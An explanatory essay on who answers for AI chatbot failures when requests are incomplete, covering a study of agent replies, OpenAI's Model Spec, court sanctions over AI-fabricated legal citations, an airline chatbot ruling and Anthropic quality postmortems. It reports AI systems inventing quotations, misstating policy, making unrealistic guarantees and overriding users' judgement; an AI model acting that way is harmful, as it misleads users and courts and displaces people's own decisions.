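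Of the 480 replies, 258 (54%) failed. Of these, 222 left at least one of the reader's questions unanswered. For example, one referred to a research paper as "R07", a label the user had never seen. Seventy-three failures, including some of those 222, didn't answer the request, and 17 replies were in the wrong language. The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5.

Replies failed most often when the agent had done the most work on its own, with 70% failing after three or more rounds of tool use, compared with 48% after none. Agents invent names for files and results as they work, then use those names in the reply as if the user knew them. Memory makes this worse, since 23% of the invented names first appeared in notes the agent had loaded from an earlier session.

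A single unexplained term was enough to fail a reply, and human judges were usually just as strict. When five people judged 300 replies, the majority failed 71% of those in which the reader model had found exactly one gap. The majority also failed 26% of those in which the reader model had found no gaps, so it missed some problems.

Jiang and colleagues then rewrote replies at 256 points in the projects:

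| Remedy | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Tell the agent what the user has and hasn't seen | 50% |
| Tell it what the reply must contain | 43% |
| Have a second model rewrite the reply to the same requirements | 36% |

The requirements included answering the latest message first, giving the result, and defining every name the user hadn't seen. They also reduced the average number of errors and omissions per reply from 1.41 to 1.07. In a blind comparison at 83 of the points, human judges failed 52% of the original replies and 32% of the second model's versions.

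Rewriting works better here than it would for Maya's request because the second model can read the agent's work and find out what "R07" means. But more than a third of the rewritten replies still failed, and a user who receives a failed reply has to ask what it means.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives guidance on unclear requests. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, where it argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

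In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one. According to Mowshowitz, when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings if it can, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection. This guidance includes most of the options open to Maya's chatbot, but "as needed" leaves the model to judge when a question is worth asking.

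The Spec also limits how far a model should go in filling gaps. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The model may point out that the user might regret something, such as sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to do it.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. A chatbot that followed this advice wouldn't assume that Maya wants the same kind of lock at home as at the office.

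Published guidance doesn't guarantee that a model will behave this way. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against such documents, gives an example of GPT-4.1 breaking a guideline on optimism by making unrealistic guarantees. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". For now, Maya should still mention the keypad.

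## Who should answer for a failure that a better request would have prevented?

Either Maya or the chatbot's developer could have prevented the wrong recommendation. So could the neighbour, by buying a smartphone, but nobody would blame the neighbour. To blame someone, we also need a reason to think they should have acted differently.

Different parties may also answer for the same failure in different ways. One may have to pay for the damage while another faces discipline or has to fix the product.

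### Arguments about the user and the provider

The case for holding users responsible is that they control what they write, providers warn them that chatbots make mistakes, and they can check an answer before acting on it.

Each of these is only partly true of Maya. She chose her words, but if she didn't know that some smart locks have no keypad, she had no reason to think the neighbour's phone mattered. A warning that chatbots make mistakes prepares her for a false statement, but she got a true answer to a question that left something out. She could have checked the answer by reading the product page before she ordered. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the participant whom the chatbot told to lie down in a dark room had no check that simple, and a real patient with a bleed around the brain would have had little time for one.

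The arguments for holding the provider responsible fit Maya's case better. People leave things out whenever they talk, so a company that offers an empty message box should expect one-line questions. The company also knows more than users do about how the chatbot fails, because it can study failures across many conversations, while Maya sees only her own. And it can change the chatbot, for example by training the model to ask questions.

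But a provider that expects users to omit details can't know which ones Maya omitted. Changing the model may also make other users answer needless questions. So it's reasonable to expect a provider to handle common and dangerous gaps well, but not to prevent every failure that a question could have prevented. If Maya couldn't have known what to mention and the model's guess was sensible, the wrong lock may be nobody's fault.

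### Lawyers who file invented citations

The arguments for holding users responsible are much stronger when the user is a lawyer. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The judges found that the lawyer had used AI to write most or all of the brief, hadn't checked it, and had then given them misleading answers. They would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been frank.

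The court had earlier considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules on accuracy were enough. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance of the risks, if they ever could.

Using a trusted tool does not excuse the user either. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw. A staff member uploaded case documents, the tool drafted the brief, and the lawyer worked on the draft for six hours. The brief cited real legal authorities but included quotations that appear in none of them. It also described an earlier decision that upheld a sentencing increase as having reversed it. The lawyer admitted not checking the draft properly and said the program was unfamiliar. The court removed the lawyer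 from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline.

Neither ruling depended on how the lawyer had worded the request. A better request might have prevented the false quotations, but the lawyers had a duty to verify what they filed. The Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026) reports that a California appeals court held that lawyers can't delegate this duty and must check every authority personally. The National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) describes a New York judge who imposed case-ending sanctions over repeated false citations but did not oppose using AI for research and writing.

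Courts have also considered who else could have caught the errors. In a California case described by the ABA Journal, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 over fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't alerted it to the fabrications. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility.

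A person may also rely on AI without meaning to use a chatbot. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that English prosecutors cited a case that doesn't exist. *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that a senior prosecutor had relied on the case when deciding to continue prosecuting a child, and that the *Guardian* understands it came from an AI answer in an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have written a request to a chatbot, but could still have looked up the case. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" and found that the error hadn't affected the outcome.

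These rulings show what lawyers owe to courts. No company behind the tools was a party in *Fletcher* or *Farris*, so the rulings don't establish that those companies owe nothing to lawyers or their clients.

Some evidence suggests that better tools prevent these failures. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes a database of 2,334 cases involving invented material, compiled by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin largely credits improved models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful after the penalties. Some errors may have become harder to notice, since a false quotation from a real case is less obvious than an invented case.

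### An airline and its customer

A company that puts a chatbot on its website stands between the model's developer and the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay a customer C$812.02 because of its chatbot's answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The reply said that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused.

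Rivers, a member of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, found negligent misrepresentation by Air Canada. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its site.

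The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt could have checked with a single click, which is less work than verifying a citation, but still won where the lawyers had lost. Being able to check an answer isn't enough to make someone responsible for not checking it. The lawyers were responsible because lawyers promise courts accuracy, which customers don't promise an airline.

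The arguments about providers apply strongly to the airline because it could expect questions about fares, knew its own policy and could correct the chatbot. A company that rents its model from a developer can't retrain it, but can still restrict what the chatbot answers or remove the chatbot.

The decision has limited weight. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court. In a message to a law discussion list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so Rivers never had to decide whether a disclaimer could have protected the airline. And Moffatt's question wasn't at fault. A customer who left out an important fact and got a true answer would find it harder to prove that the answer was misleading.

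### Use error in medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have long dealt with products that fail because of how people use them. The main US guidance is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It defines a use error as something the user does, or fails to do, that meets four conditions:

- The manufacturer expected the user to act differently.
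- The result wasn't what the user expected.
- A fault in the device wasn't the only cause.
- The result harmed someone or could have.

The definition says nothing about carelessness. It excludes only what the FDA calls abnormal use, such as sabotage or recklessness that no reasonable design could guard against. Manufacturers should try to remove other dangerous use errors, in this order of preference:

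1. Change the design, for example with a connector that can't fit the wrong part.
2. Add a protective measure, such as a low-battery alert.
3. Give people warnings, instructions or training.

Information comes last because people forget it or don't have it with them when they need it. Manufacturers should also test the finished device on at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, giving them only the training that real users would get. If people make dangerous errors, the manufacturer has to show that its new instructions work, not just promise better ones.

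The guidance isn't legally binding, even for medical devices. If a chatbot developer followed its approach when patients left out a symptom, as many did in the trial by Bean and colleagues, the developer would first try to make the chatbot ask about it, and would rely on a notice saying "check important information" only as a last resort.

The approach suits a chatbot with a defined purpose, such as ChatGPT Health, better than a general one. Manufacturers have to list the intended users, the uses and the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly. A general chatbot has no such list, and its developer would struggle to say which messages it expected. Maya's wrong lock would probably not count as harm. But the developer could still identify common, dangerous uses from its records and test them with ordinary people. It would have to repeat those tests because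 chatbots keep changing after release.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level that mattered, so they relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters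 that started the accident.

Chatbot users can be in a similar position when a confident reply gives no sign that their request was incomplete. If they act on the reply, blaming their wording overlooks how the system presented it.

One objection to the crumple zone concept is that we can't use it to determine when blame is misplaced. It applies only to people with limited control, so someone must first establish how much control they had. The lawyers in *Fletcher* and *Farris* were the people closest to the failure and took all the blame the courts assigned, but they could have looked up every quotation before filing. Excusing them as crumple zones would weaken the incentive to check. A defender of the concept might answer that lawyers who use a tool to save time are also tempted to skip the checking. That justifies examining the vendor's conduct as well, but the lawyers still decided what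 to file.

Elish also recognises that the nearest human doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had already established the cause.

### When the provider has changed something

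Chatbot users rarely have an investigation to rely on. In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* later traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the same prompt work once and fail the next time.

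Anthropic had trouble seeing the pattern too. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests missed the problem. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations. Users had far less information. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

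A single user can't easily detect such a bug. Suppose a chatbot normally gives bad answers 10% of the time, and a bug raises this to 30% for 20 users in every 1,000. If each user sends ten requests, about 12 of the 20 affected users will get three or more bad answers, but so will about 69 of the 980 others. Someone with three or more bad answers is therefore much more likely to have been unlucky than to have been affected by the bug.

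A user who rewords a failed request and gets a better answer may conclude that the wording was at fault, even if sending the original request again would have worked. The students who used Copilot often blamed their own wording. Elish warns that people who think they are at fault may not use their legal rights. They may also never report the problem, although user reports helped Anthropic find these bugs.

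A second episode involved a setting that users could have changed. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium to make the tool faster. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the default, some perhaps because they preferred the speed.

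Two further changes caused problems that users couldn't have fixed by changing a setting. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful, and a new instruction to keep replies short made its code worse. Anthropic fixed the bug and reversed the instruction. It also restored the higher default and called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff", even though any user could have avoided the effects by changing one setting.
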